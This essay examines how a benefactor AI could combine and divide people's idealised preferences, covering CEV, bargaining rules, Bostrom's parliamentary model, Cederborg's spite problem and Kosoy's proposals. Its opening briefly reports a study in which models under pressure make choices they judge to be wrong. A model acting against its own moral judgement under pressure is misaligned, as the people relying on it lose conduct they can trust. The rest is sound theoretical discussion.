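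Reflection may also change conduct without changing the underlying judgement. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes models that, under pressure, make choices they judge to be wrong. When Llama-3.1 first had to think about what was at stake, it made such choices about 30% as often as after a non-moral thinking task of the same length. A person could readily endorse this change in advance, because it brings their actions closer to a judgement they already hold.

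*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) reports the closest experiment to open-ended reflection on one's own values. Six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that guide a model's behaviour, starting from a blank page. Over 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in all six models, but the models differed greatly in when they considered themselves finished. Both Claude models chose to stop in every run, and Claude Opus 4.5 usually did so early. GPT-4o chose to stop in only 11% of its runs and once reached its 101st version. Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, which may differ from how the models would behave.

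*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put survey questions to 106 models and found that the advanced ones share a narrow, idealised set of values that does not reflect the diversity of human values. This agreement is weak evidence that deliberation would lead people to the same values. A simpler explanation is that companies train their models on similar text to be similar kinds of assistant.

### Whether to expect people to converge

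The best argument for convergence comes from ordinary experience with moral questions. When people reflect, they often reach conclusions that their earlier selves would find persuasive, and they tend to move towards the views of those who have thought longer and already know the counterarguments. If you had to give someone control of the future, you might care more about whether they would work hard to find out what is right than about their present opinions. That priority makes most sense if reflection leads people in similar directions.

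Beings who live together benefit from rules against theft and violence, so evolution and social life could plausibly lead quite different minds to similar norms, much as birds, bats and insects evolved wings separately. Some disagreement also rests on factual mistakes like Ben's, which information can correct.

But rules against theft are useful for almost any goal. A society that loved paperclips and one that loved staples would both forbid stealing but still want different things. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) similarly argues that people who disagree about what ultimately matters can all want health, wealth and freedom at present, because these help with so much else. As technology lets people pursue their ultimate ends more directly, what they want diverges. A life designed for the most pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with few preferences left to satisfy,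 which would disappoint anyone who thinks a good life consists of satisfied preferences.

Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Forethought compares the moral reflection people have done so far to a short walk. Two people who leave the same spot in directions 5 degrees apart are less than a metre from each other after 10 metres, but nearly 9 miles apart after 100 miles. If people agree now partly because they have hardly begun to reflect, further reflection could lead them to disagree more. The comparison assumes that nothing steers reflection towards the same answer, and people who believe in convergence reject that assumption.

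Forethought asks what could lead people who deliberate to the same view. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people wouldn't want to act on them, or would rather not learn them. If there are none, there is no obvious reason for people with different starting points and ways of reflecting to reach exactly the same view. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) goes further and denies that people's ethics rest on a shared human core. Laukkonen and colleagues more cautiously decline to assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint to extrapolate to.

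People might also ignore the result of their reflection. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present, and suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would see no justification for favouring your partner over a stranger. Forethought doubts that you would act on this. It suspects that most people today would find such reflection senseless, expect it not to change their minds, or see their idealised self as alien and undesirable. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual and logical errors and let everyone reflect far more, but people would still choose which advisers to use and whether to listen.

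The case against convergence is strongest when convergence means very precise agreement. Forethought asks whether people would converge closely enough to produce a nearly ideal future, which it thinks is a narrow target. Dividing 12 units of building materials requires much less agreement. Ana, Ben and Cleo could disagree forever about the ultimate good and still agree that curing Ben matters more than a garden wall. Long deliberation seems most likely to produce partial agreement on many factual questions, on many rules for living together and on rejecting obvious horrors. People would probably still disagree about how to use resources beyond that, although they might make mutually beneficial trades.

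### Acting on many answers

If Ana's reflection could end in several places, a benefactor could choose to act only on the preferences that all of them share. Suppose the benefactor simulates 100 courses of reflection, and Ana wants a garden after all of them, with a wall after 60 and without one after 40. The benefactor can set aside materials for a garden and leave the wall undecided. This is the safest way to use idealised preferences, because it works whichever course was the right one. But each additional course can only reduce what they all share, and a few bizarre ones could leave no shared preferences to act on.

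The same approach applied to a whole population would discard most of what individuals want. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, instead define the will of humanity as the considered judgements of every person, whether or not they agree. They think leaving out part of anyone's will from the start is ethically dubious. They represent the will of humanity as a table with a row for each person and a column for each item, such as a policy or a hope for one's children. Each entry measures how well the item fits that person's will. A similar table with a row for each of Ana's 100 possible selves would preserve all their disagreements, but Konya and colleagues leave open how to turn such a table into a decision.

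One way to combine the selves' preferences is to average their scores for each design. Suppose the 60 selves score the wall 10 and the open garden 0, the other 40 do the reverse, and all of them give a half-height wall 2. The wall then averages 6, the open garden 4 and the half-height wall 2. Averaging the designs instead of the scores would be a mistake, because it would give Ana the half-height wall, which none of her selves likes.

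However, the result depends on which courses the benefactor chose to simulate. If it added 30 more in which the summer with the neighbours came last and Ana favoured the open garden, the open garden would win by about 5.4 to 4.6. Averaging therefore replaces Carlsmith's problem of choosing a procedure with that of deciding how much weight to give each one. It also assumes that all the selves use the same scale.

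The benefactor could instead show Ana where the different courses lead and let her choose. This fits Carlsmith's view best, and it is the only one of these approaches that ensures she accepts the result as she is now. It works well for a garden but badly for conclusions she can't yet understand. Forethought compares this difficulty to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Her choice may also depend on which future she sees first, so the benefactor should vary the order and check whether her choice changes.

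Ana's choice of which possible self to trust can also affect Ben and Cleo. If the open garden needs 3 units instead of the walled garden's 6, it would fit within the 12 units alongside Ben's clinic and Cleo's observatory.

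## How to divide finite resources among idealised preferences

Suppose a benefactor has worked out what Ana, Ben and Cleo would each want on reflection, or has found an acceptable way to combine the answers they would reach through different courses of reflection. The benefactor still has only 12 units of building materials and needs a rule for dividing them.

Formally, there are *n* people, and a utility function *u*ᵢ represents the idealised preferences of person *i*. An outcome is feasible if it uses no more resources than the budget, *R*. The benefactor must choose one feasible outcome, given *R* and all the utility functions. One outcome is a *Pareto improvement* on another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. A benefactor has no reason to pass up such an improvement, but this usually rules out only waste. Once everything useful has been allocated, giving one person more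 means giving another less, and the division rules disagree about when to do that.

### Two people and five rules

Suppose two people, A and B, divide 12 units of a resource. A receives *x* and B receives 12 − *x*. A has satiable preferences, which 4 units fully satisfy, so A's utility is min(*x*, 4)/4. It rises from 0 to 1 over the first 4 units and then stays at 1. B has linear preferences and gains equally from every unit, so B's utility is (12 − *x*)/12. If they don't agree on a division, both get nothing and have a utility of 0.

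The *raw sum* adds up people's utilities on whatever scales they come in and picks the outcome with the largest total. Suppose someone writes B's utility as 12 − *x*, or one per unit, which describes the same preferences. Each unit then adds 1 to the total if B gets it and at most ¼ if A gets it, so B gets everything.

The *rescaled sum*, which economists call relative utilitarianism, sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1 before adding the scores. Each of the first 4 units adds ¼ to the total if A gets it and 1/12 if B does, and A gains nothing from more than 4. A therefore gets 4 units and B gets 8.

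*Nash bargaining*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, chooses the division that maximises the product of people's gains over the disagreement point, rather than the sum. If A gets *x* units, the product is (*x*/4) × (12 − *x*)/12 until A has 4 units, and it rises with *x*. Beyond 4 units it falls, because B's utility drops while A's stays the same. A therefore gets 4 units and B gets 8, as before, with a product of 1 × ⅔.

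*Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining* gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could gain. Setting *x*/4 equal to (12 − *x*)/12 gives *x* = 3, so A gets 3 units and B gets 9, each three-quarters of their maximum. *Fair Utilitarianism* explains that Kalai and Smorodinsky equalised the rescaled utilities instead of maximising their sum.

*Equal shares with trade* gives A and B 6 units each and lets them trade. A can use only 4, so A can give the other 2 to B at no loss, perhaps in return for a favour.

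| Rule | A receives | B receives | A's utility (0 to 1) | B's utility (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum, with B's utility at one per unit | 0 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Rescaled sum | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Nash bargaining | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining | 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Equal shares, before trade | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Equal shares, after A passes on 2 units | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.67 |

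Three of the rules produce a split of 4 and 8 only because A is so easy to satisfy. If both people had linear preferences, every split would give a rescaled total of 1, so the rescaled sum couldn't be used to choose between them. Both bargaining rules would give each person 6 units.

Nash bargaining requires that removing options that would not have been chosen leaves the result unchanged, but Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining violates this condition. If B can no longer receive more than 9 units, B's best possible outcome gets worse, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now gives A about 3.7 units and B about 8.3, although a split of 3 and 9 is still available.

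Nash's rule has a different fault. It can leave someone worse off when their opportunities improve. Suppose two people can have utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) or any lottery over these. Nash's rule picks (0.75, 0.75). If (1, 0.7) replaces (0.75, 0.75) as an option, then whatever utility the first person gets, the second can get at least as much as before, and usually more. Yet Nash's rule now gives the second person only 0.7. Kalai and Smorodinsky designed their rule to prevent this.

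### Whose units to use

*Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* points out that people can easily manipulate the raw sum by changing the scale on which they report their utilities. Nash, Kalai and Smorodinsky therefore required that a change of scale make no difference. Under Nash's rule, writing B's utility as 12 − *x* multiplies every product by 12, so the largest is still at *x* = 4.

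Rescaling from 0 to 1 also removes the problem, and *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) gives the rescaled numbers an exact meaning. Suppose you would be just as happy with an outcome as with a gamble that gives you your best outcome with probability p and your worst otherwise. Your utility for that outcome is then p. B would be just as happy with 6 units as with a 50% chance of all 12, so B's utility for 6 units is 0.5.

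Karni and Weymark build on a 1955 theorem by Harsanyi. If every person's preferences and society's ranking satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk, and society always favours Pareto improvements, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. Karni and Weymark add an impartiality condition, which says that society should be indifferent between two options when two people have opposing preferences of equal strength on the rescaled measure and everyone else is indifferent. Everyone's rescaled utility then gets the same weight.

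They say that using this measure to compare different people is a normative judgement, and that it treats people as equally capable of wellbeing even if they aren't. It can have strange results. Suppose A is terrified of torture and B isn't. On A's scale, torture is 0, having nothing is 0.9 and having 4 units is 1. Each unit now adds only 0.025 to A's utility, less than the 1/12 it adds to B's, so B gets everything. A's fear of torture has made A's ordinary wishes count for less. The benefactor could leave torture off the scale because it isn't going to happen, but then people's claims depend on which outcomes are included.

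Rules that ignore scale also discard comparisons between people that seem obvious. Ana's garden, Ben's clinic and Cleo's observatory need 6, 4 and 5 units, so the budget covers any two but not all three. If each project is worth 1 to the person who wants it and an unfinished project is worth nothing, the rescaled sum is 2 whichever pair the benefactor builds. If lotteries are allowed, both bargaining rules give each person a two-thirds chance of getting their project. But Ben needs his clinic to cure his lungs, and most people would build it and draw lots between the garden and the observatory.

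To justify that, the benefactor has to compare Ben's recovery with Cleo's observatory on a common scale. Harsanyi thought people could do this by imagining themselves in each other's circumstances, which *Fair Utilitarianism* calls "empathic projection". An AI that could predict people's idealised preferences might be very good at this. It would still need a reason to put the strength of feeling it imagined in Ben on the same scale as the strength it imagined in Cleo.

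Dividing the resources equally avoids the comparison. Each person gets 4 units, so Ben can build his clinic, and Ana and Cleo can pool their 8 units and toss a coin, which gives each of them a 50% chance. This result seems right, but it protects Ben only because his clinic needs no more than 4 units. If the clinic needed 6 units and the garden needed 4, Ana could build her garden, but Ben would have to pool his units with Cleo's and toss a coin for his health, unless someone gave him their share.

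The benefactor may also lack the numbers that the other rules require. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Murthy and colleagues) proposes a bargaining method for this case. The mediator knows only the direction in which each party would most like to change a proposal, not how much they would gain. This information is easier to get, and nobody can gain influence by declaring larger numbers. However, the mediator can't tell from it that Ben's need is more urgent.

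### What happens without an agreement

A bargaining rule also needs a disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, note that someone who has little to gain from an agreement is in a stronger position. Suppose B would keep 6 units without a deal and A would still have nothing. Nash bargaining then maximises *x*(6 − *x*), up to a constant, and gives A 3 units instead of 4. Using present ownership as the disagreement point would therefore carry much of today's inequality into the result.

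People who can choose their own fallback have a reason to make threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* considers bargains over money in which the parties maximise their total and split the gain over their fallbacks equally. If the total is 12 and the fallback gives each party 4, they get 6 each. Suppose one commits to a fallback that would leave her with 3 and the other with 0. The gain is now 9, so she gets 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 and the other gets 4.5. Her threat makes failing to agree worse for both, but she profits because it lowers the other's fallback more than her own.

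Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, and treat the theories as bargainers. No particular outcome would actually follow if the theories failed to agree, so someone has to choose a disagreement point. They consider giving each theory its worst available outcome, doing nothing, and using a *random dictator*, a lottery in which each theory's chance of getting its favourite outcome equals the probability that it is true. In a population, each person would have an equal chance of getting their favourite outcome.

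They tentatively conclude that bargaining is a worse way to handle moral uncertainty than at least one method that adds up the theories' values. That doesn't settle whether bargaining is a worse way to divide resources among people, because people, unlike theories, can have a complaint about being sacrificed for someone else's larger gain.

### A parliament that expects a lottery

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed the parliamentary model for a person who is unsure about morality. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. For CEV, the delegates would represent people instead of theories. The model uses the random dictator as its disagreement point, the outcome if the delegates fail to agree.

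If delegates expected the majority always to win, 51% of them could ignore the rest. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. The parliament actually takes the option with the most votes, so a random draw can never select an option that few delegates support.

Suppose 51 delegates want one outcome and 49 want another. Each outcome is worth 1 to its supporters and 0 to everyone else, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to all of them. Under majority rule, the 51 would vote for their favourite and get 1. If the delegates expect a lottery weighted by votes, the 51 expect an average of 0.51 and the 49 expect 0.49, so both groups prefer the compromise. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, count this as a main advantage of the model, because even a large majority has a reason to make concessions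 to a small minority. They distinguish the model from an actual random dictatorship, since the delegates negotiate first and may all vote for a compromise.

Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but they can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. This is harder in CEV, whose extrapolated people are supposed to know what the AI knows. The AI would have to remove their knowledge of how it counts the votes.

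Separate votes can also produce circular decisions. For example, a third of the delegates might rank three options in the order X, Y, Z, another third Y, Z, X, and the rest Z, X, Y. Two-thirds then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. Taking all decisions in one vote avoids this but makes the vote enormously complicated.

### When some people want others to suffer

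Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, found a more serious fault. He imagines a small group of fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI can devise. They are not bluffing to get a better deal. Suppose they are 1% of the population and that, compared with nothing, the hell they want is 100 times as bad for other people as heaven would be good. Heaven is then worth 1 to the other 99% and hell is worth −100. If those people agree among themselves about heaven, a random dictator offers them

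0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

The other 99% of the population value an empty future at 0, which is better for them than the lottery, so they would do better to give the fanatics every resource in the universe and cease to exist. They would even vote for a mild hell over the lottery. The lottery was supposed to protect minorities, but it has given the fanatics, who are 1% of the population, control of the future even though it is never held.

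More generally, if a fraction *f* of people want a hell that is *h* times as bad as heaven is good, everyone else's expected value is (1 − *f*) − *fh*, counting heaven as 1. This is negative whenever *h* is greater than (1 − *f*)/*f*. If one person in a thousand is a fanatic, hell has to be more than 999 times as bad as heaven is good. Cederborg thinks a sufficiently clever AI could always devise something worse than any punishment the heretics had agreed to, so he sees no limit on what they would accept to avoid it.

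One reply is that utility functions should be bounded. If people's disutility levels off, a terrible punishment is already nearly as bad as the worst one, and the heretics would gain almost nothing by agreeing to it. Cederborg accepts that this would block the extreme result, but doubts that such functions describe people correctly.

He also has a version that needs no extreme punishment, in which a spiteful person gives up his wish to hurt others in exchange for extra resources. Suppose 1% of people are spiteful, and everyone else's utility equals their share of all resources. If the spiteful people wanted only resources, the others would refuse any deal that left them less than 99%. But if the punishment is 49 times as bad as having everything is good, the others expect a utility of 0.99 − 0.01 × 49 = 0.5, so they would accept as little as half the resources. The more harm someone wants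 to do, the more the others will give him not to do it. Someone who wants animals to be safe and meat-eaters to suffer can therefore have much more influence than someone who only wants animals to be safe.

Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's objection in his 2023 note on Arbital and added that anyone who might fail to see the problem, potentially including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

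Cederborg proposes to fix this by restricting which preferences the parliament considers. A preference about Steve would count only if it expresses concern for Steve's wellbeing or if Steve would approve of counting it. The same rule would apply to everyone, so the fanatics' delegates could no longer vote to punish the heretics, and the heretics would not need to make concessions to prevent it. This restriction is less drastic than Harsanyi's exclusion of all external preferences, because a stranger's hope that Ben recovers would still count.

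However, the exception for concern may be too broad. A million people could vote to stop the woman who wants to give a kidney to a stranger, and because they are concerned for her health, their votes would count whether or not she approves. Always requiring the affected person's approval would protect her will better, but it would also stop other people's concern from protecting someone who is harming himself.

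The rule also doesn't cover minds that don't exist yet. A fanatic might be satisfied if the AI created new heretics and tortured them, and nobody who exists now could veto this as a preference about themselves. Another proposal would forbid any outcome containing a being who doesn't consent to be there, and would always let beings choose death. If the AI could guarantee this, no life could be much worse than not existing, and the −100 in Cederborg's sum would disappear. But fanatics could ask for minds designed to consent to their own punishment.

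Changing the disagreement point is a simpler repair. If failure to agree means that everyone dies, nobody has to accept an outcome worse than death. But this gives each person a veto. Someone who sincerely prefers an empty universe to one with any suffering may reject every agreement that the others would accept, leaving no Pareto improvement on everyone dying.

### Private utopias

Kosoy uses death as the disagreement point because she expects a misaligned AI to kill everyone if people fail to build an aligned one. She suggests that a reasonable bargain would do at least as well as giving a private utopia to each person alive when the AI starts running. Each person could choose how isolated their utopia is from the others, and people who agreed on a common utopia could combine theirs. The AI could create any number of inhabitants for each utopia. This resembles Nozick's framework, except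 that the worlds take resources, which the AI has to divide.

She thinks this would be close to the best outcome from most individuals' points of view, because people care little about what happens far away from them, even if they say otherwise. She also prefers it to giving majorities more power. Most people might be disgusted by gay sex and want there to be none anywhere, for example, and she would rather accept things she disapproves of in distant worlds than let other people control her life.

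Nash bargaining might not guarantee her even this much. Suppose a million people each gain 0.001% in utility from seeing a celebrity humiliated. These gains multiply the Nash product by 1.00001 to the power of a million, or about 22,000. The benefactor could cut the celebrity's utility to a thousandth of what it was, and the product would still be about 22 times as large as before. Kosoy therefore leans towards Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining, which in effect raises the position of whoever is worst off relative to their own best outcome. However, very large differences in how much people could gain might distort its result.

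Wei Dai objected that people spend much of their lives competing for status, which is hard to do in isolation, and that some would fill their utopias with low-status people to dominate or copies of their enemies to punish. Kosoy answered that nobody could simulate an existing person without that person's consent. She conceded that people could create others to dominate, and that this could be bad, but still thought it far better than extinction.

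The weakest part of Kosoy's proposal is that only people alive at the start take part in the bargain, so a created servant's treatment depends on whether some existing person cares enough to bargain for it. Her reasons for the restriction are practical. The AI can reliably identify only existing people, and only they have to agree to its launch. Neither reason gives the servant grounds to accept the arrangement.

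Dai also worried about waste. To someone who wants as much happiness as possible from every unit of resources, billions of ordinary private utopias might be almost as disappointing as a dead universe. Kosoy replied that hardly anyone is a utilitarian of this kind, and that if most people turned out to be utilitarians, the bargain would reflect it. Dai was concerned about people who don't yet know what they value and may conclude thousands of years later that the utilitarians were right.

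### Kosoy's two-stage procedure

Kosoy later proposed a procedure that uses something like private utopias as the starting point for further deals. The initial bargain excludes people's wishes about each other, and the later deals take those wishes into account once everyone has a secure position.

Let *x*ᵢ be everything that person *i* ever experiences, *x*₋ᵢ the experiences of all the other people in the bargain, and *y* everything else that anyone cares about but nobody observes directly. A utility function *u* can depend on all three. Kosoy defines a "denosing operator", *D*ᵢ, which replaces person *i*'s utility function with a less nosy one:

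(*D*ᵢ*u*)(*x*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ, *y*) = max over *x*′ of *u*(*x*ᵢ, *x*′, *y*).

Here *x*′ ranges over all the experiences the other people could have. The new function scores an outcome as if everyone else were having the experiences person *i* would most like them to have, so their actual experiences no longer affect the score.

For example, suppose Dora's utility is the value of her own life, which ranges from 0 to 6, plus 4 if Ben stays ill. The operator changes this to the value of her own life plus 4, whatever happens to Ben. She then has no reason to bargain for him to stay ill. She still wants resources for her own life, so the operator doesn't end competition for the budget.

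The procedure then has two stages:

1. Everyone bargains with their denosed utility functions, and the disagreement point is that everyone dies. Call the result μ₀, which may be a lottery over outcomes.
2. The AI works out how good μ₀ is for each person according to their real utility function. These values become the disagreement point for another bargain, in which everyone uses their real utilities. Its result, μ₁, is what the AI carries out.

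Suppose μ₀ gives Dora a good life and Ben his clinic, with real utilities of 6 for her and 10 for him. In the bargain that follows, Dora can admit that she would like Ben to be ill. But Ben will not accept any outcome worth less than 10 to him, so she would have to offer him something he wants more than his health.

The later bargain also allows trades that benefit both sides. Suppose Ana's world has bullfights and Cleo's has caged songbirds. Each would lose 1 by giving up her own custom and gain 3 if the other gave up hers. If both customs end, each is better off by 2. So the procedure still gives their wishes about each other's worlds some influence, unlike Harsanyi's rule.

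Her procedure also removes most of the leverage that Cederborg's fanatics had. In the initial bargain, the fanatics act as if the heretics were already suffering as much as the fanatics could wish, so they ask only for what they want for themselves. If the next bargain fails, the heretics still have good lives instead of a chance of hell.

But beings whom the AI creates later are not parties to the bargain, so their lives seem to belong to *y*, which the operator leaves alone. A fanatic could still bargain for new heretics to suffer. For people with extreme views, Kosoy suggested an "amplified" operator, which also imagines that *y* is already as they would like. The AI can't apply this operator to everyone, because then nobody would care about *y* and the bargain could not determine it, so someone has to decide who counts as extreme. One reader feared that a rule aimed at people who would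 accept everyone's death could also silence altruists who worry about extreme suffering. Kosoy was willing to apply the amplified operator to people who would truly prefer an empty universe, but thought few such people existed.

### Copies inside someone else's experience

Her procedure assumes that the AI can separate one person's experiences from another's. The same reader imagined someone who wants to experience Ben's suffering in every detail. That experience might have to contain a working simulation of Ben, which would be a copy of him who suffers. If the AI treats the simulation as part of the other person's experience, that person may choose it freely in the initial bargain. The suffering copy then becomes part of the disagreement point, and Ben can't remove it later without giving something up in return.

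If the AI instead protects the copy as it protects Ben, the other person gets an unpleasant experience they didn't expect. For example, someone who wanted to experience Hitler's suffering might have to live through Hitler's fantasies coming true. The boundary is even less clear for someone who wants to *become* a suffering copy of Ben, or to make 10 billion copies of himself and turn them all into suffering Bens.

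Kosoy hoped to solve this with a mathematical theory of which computations a physical world contains. An improved operator would treat the running of other people's minds as outside a person's concern. Almost any experience would then count as satisfying a wish to watch Ben suffer, since the operator could interpret anything as a simulation of Ben. She acknowledged that the theory had a larger unsolved problem. The reader also doubted that the operator would catch indirect wishes, such as a wish to see suffering along with strong evidence that it is really Ben's. Blocking all such references to other people might also block harmless ones, such as a wish to have dinner with the real Ben.

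### False reports

Every rule except equal shares requires information about people's preferences, and people have a reason to lie if they expect their answers to affect their share. Suppose B claims that getting fewer than 10 units would be worse than no agreement. If the benefactor believes this, A can get at most 2 units. A could try to protect the original 4 units by claiming that getting any fewer would be worse than no agreement. The two claims would then add up to 14 units when only 12 are available, so no agreement would be possible and both would get nothing.

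Kosoy proposed giving everyone an AI "lawyer" to present their case as effectively as possible. People could tell their lawyers the truth, and the result wouldn't favour those who happened to be good at bargaining. Dai replied that the lawyers would have the same reason to lie as their clients. Each would claim that some acceptable outcomes were worse than death, and would keep adding such claims until the risk of failure outweighed the possible gain. There would therefore always be some chance that the bargain failed and everyone died. A milder disagreement point would make failure less terrible but would encourage the lawyers to lie more.

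Kosoy agreed that her solution wasn't very satisfactory. She suggested that the AI could instead learn people's preferences from uploaded copies of their minds, or from what they did before they had any reason to mislead it. It could also start from assumptions about human values that rule out the most blatant lies, or use very reliable lie detectors, though she wasn't sure these could detect self-deception.

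An AI that extrapolates people's wishes from their minds would not need to ask them what they want. But if people knew years beforehand that its rule would reward spite, some might try to become spiteful. If they succeeded, the AI would find that spite adopted as a bargaining tactic had become a real preference, unless it extrapolated their wishes far enough to undo the change.

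## How much idealised preferences would ask for

In the two-person example, A had a use for only 4 of the 12 units, while B wanted all 12. If the stock grew to 12,000 units, A would still want only 4, which is a three-thousandth of the stock instead of a third, but B would want all 12,000. How severe scarcity is therefore depends on how quickly people's idealised preferences level off, as well as on how much there is to divide.

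Suppose 1,000 people are like A and two are like B. The 1,000 need 4,000 units in total, so with a stock of 12 nearly everyone goes short. With 12,000, the benefactor can satisfy all 1,000 and have 8,000 units left. The two linear people will compete for the remainder, however large it is. Their dispute need not affect anyone else, provided the benefactor's rule stops them from taking what the others need. Adding up utilities on their original scales gave B everything when there were 12 units, and it would do the same with 12,000.

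### How much people say they want

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they wanted in their "absolutely ideal life". Participants chose a prize in a hypothetical lottery because, as BusinessMirror's *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life* (2022) explains, they might have asked for less if they imagined having to work long hours, make risky investments or commit crimes to get the money. The prizes started at $10,000 and increased tenfold at each step, up to $100 billion.

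In 86% of the countries, a majority thought $10 million or less would be enough, and in some countries a majority thought $1 million or less would be. Between 8% and 39% of people, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get. These people tended to be younger, live in cities, and value power, success and independence. Even 8% of the world's population is more than 600 million people, and no finite stock of resources would be enough for them if they meant their answer literally.

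If wants grew in step with income, unlimited wants should be more common in richer countries. Bain and Bongiorno found no link between unlimited wants and a country's economic development. This is only indirect evidence, because the study compared different people instead of following the same people as they got richer. According to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, a later account of the study, economists who responded said the study had missed evidence.

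Even a modest answer of $10 million per person adds up to $80 quadrillion for the world's 8 billion people, about 5,000 times the $16 trillion that Forethought gives as the total wealth of today's billionaires. But Forethought also thinks that whoever directs society after advanced AI could be millions or even billions of times richer than we are, which would make $10 million per person easy to provide.

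The question also encouraged people to think about their own lives. Someone who would be content with $1 million might still want an end to factory farming, and the lottery prize they choose for an ideal life wouldn't measure that wish. The participants also didn't know about everything a future society could offer. Few people today plan for an extra thousand years of healthy life, but many might want one if they could have it.

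### Whether richer people leave more for others

One hopeful view is that people will soon have enough for themselves and give the rest to others. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes this using *quasilinear* utility, in which one part of a person's utility levels off while another keeps rising at a constant rate.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of someone whose utility is √*x* + 0.025*y*, where *x* is the dollars they spend on basics and *y* is the dollars they spend on a good they always want more of. The next dollar of basics adds about 1/(2√*x*), which is 0.05 at *x* = 100 and 0.025 at *x* = 400. A dollar of the other good always adds 0.025, so the person spends the first $400 on basics and everything else on the other good. Basics take up 4% of a $10,000 budget, but only 0.04% of a $1 million budget.

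If the other good is the welfare of strangers, even a slightly altruistic person will give away almost everything once they are rich enough. The mathematics is the same if the good is selfish, such as simulations of oneself, which is Forethought's example. People might also value twice as many years of bliss twice as much, or want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive stops wanting more money after overtaking everyone else, but if many people want this, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all.

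The habits of today's richest people give some support to the pessimists. Forethought estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth at a 5% real return, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. Much of the other 94% stays invested, and some may go to charity later. But billionaires met their basic needs long ago, so people evidently don't start giving away most of their income as soon as they have enough.

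Resources would still be scarce even if reflection made people more generous, because some generous goals can always use more. A wish for a house by the sea can be fully met within one galaxy, but someone who wants as many happy lives as possible would have a use for every galaxy. Forethought suggests that reflecting with the help of superintelligent AI might make such linear preferences, which value each additional unit of resources equally, more common. If so, the people whose wishes the benefactor had idealised could be much harder to satisfy than the people in the survey.

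### Easygoing and fussy views

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calls a moral view "easygoing" if, on that view, many likely futures are nearly as good as the best achievable one. It calls a view "fussy" if hardly any likely futures are even half as good as the best, unless people try much harder than they do now to bring about the best outcome.

Suppose that, on one view, *x* galaxies full of good lives have a value of *x*/(*x* + 1). One galaxy achieves half the possible value, and nine achieve 90%. On a linear view, every galaxy adds the same amount of value. We could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society spread across the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. A linear view also requires people to use each galaxy in almost exactly the best way, because there are no spare galaxies to make up for inefficient use.

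A view can also be fussy even if a modest amount of good is enough to satisfy it. Suppose that, on some view, good and bad things are counted separately, and one star system full of flourishing people brings the value of the future close to its upper limit. One other star system full of equally intense suffering could then cancel most of that value, and more flourishing elsewhere could hardly make up for it. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so misusing even a minute fraction of them could lose most of the future's value on this view. Forethought thinks most plausible views are fussy for one reason or another.

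That argument is about which moral view is correct. A benefactor who aims to give people what they want must consider the views they would hold on reflection, and many of these could be easygoing even if Forethought is right. But people who are content with few resources for themselves may still object strongly to suffering anywhere else, and the benefactor can satisfy them only by controlling what everyone else does.

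### What groups can gain from trade

If groups value different things, trade can give each most of what it wants. In an example from Forethought, most people have common-sense values and want a utopia in the Milky Way, while a smaller group of utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible, wherever it is.

Suppose each group starts with half of every galaxy. The common-sense group's utility is the share of the Milky Way it controls, and the utilitarians' utility is their share of all 20 billion galaxies, so both groups start at 0.5. The common-sense group then trades its half of all the other galaxies for the utilitarians' half of the Milky Way. Its utility rises to 1, and the utilitarians' rises to 1 − 1/20,000,000,000, or 0.99999999995. The utilitarians could make a similar deal even if they started with only 1% of every galaxy, because the common-sense group has no use for the other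 galaxies.

Groups can also trade because they want resources at different times or feel differently about risk. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two great powers that each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or 1. If each tenfold increase is worth the same to them, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units. Agreeing beforehand to take 5,000 each would be far better for both.

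Someone with linear preferences would value the same gamble at about 5,000 units. They could buy it from a more cautious owner for 1,000, leaving both better off by their own standards. On average, trades like this move resources to people whose wants never level off. These trades are fair to the people who make them, but they could leave less for people born later who need a share.

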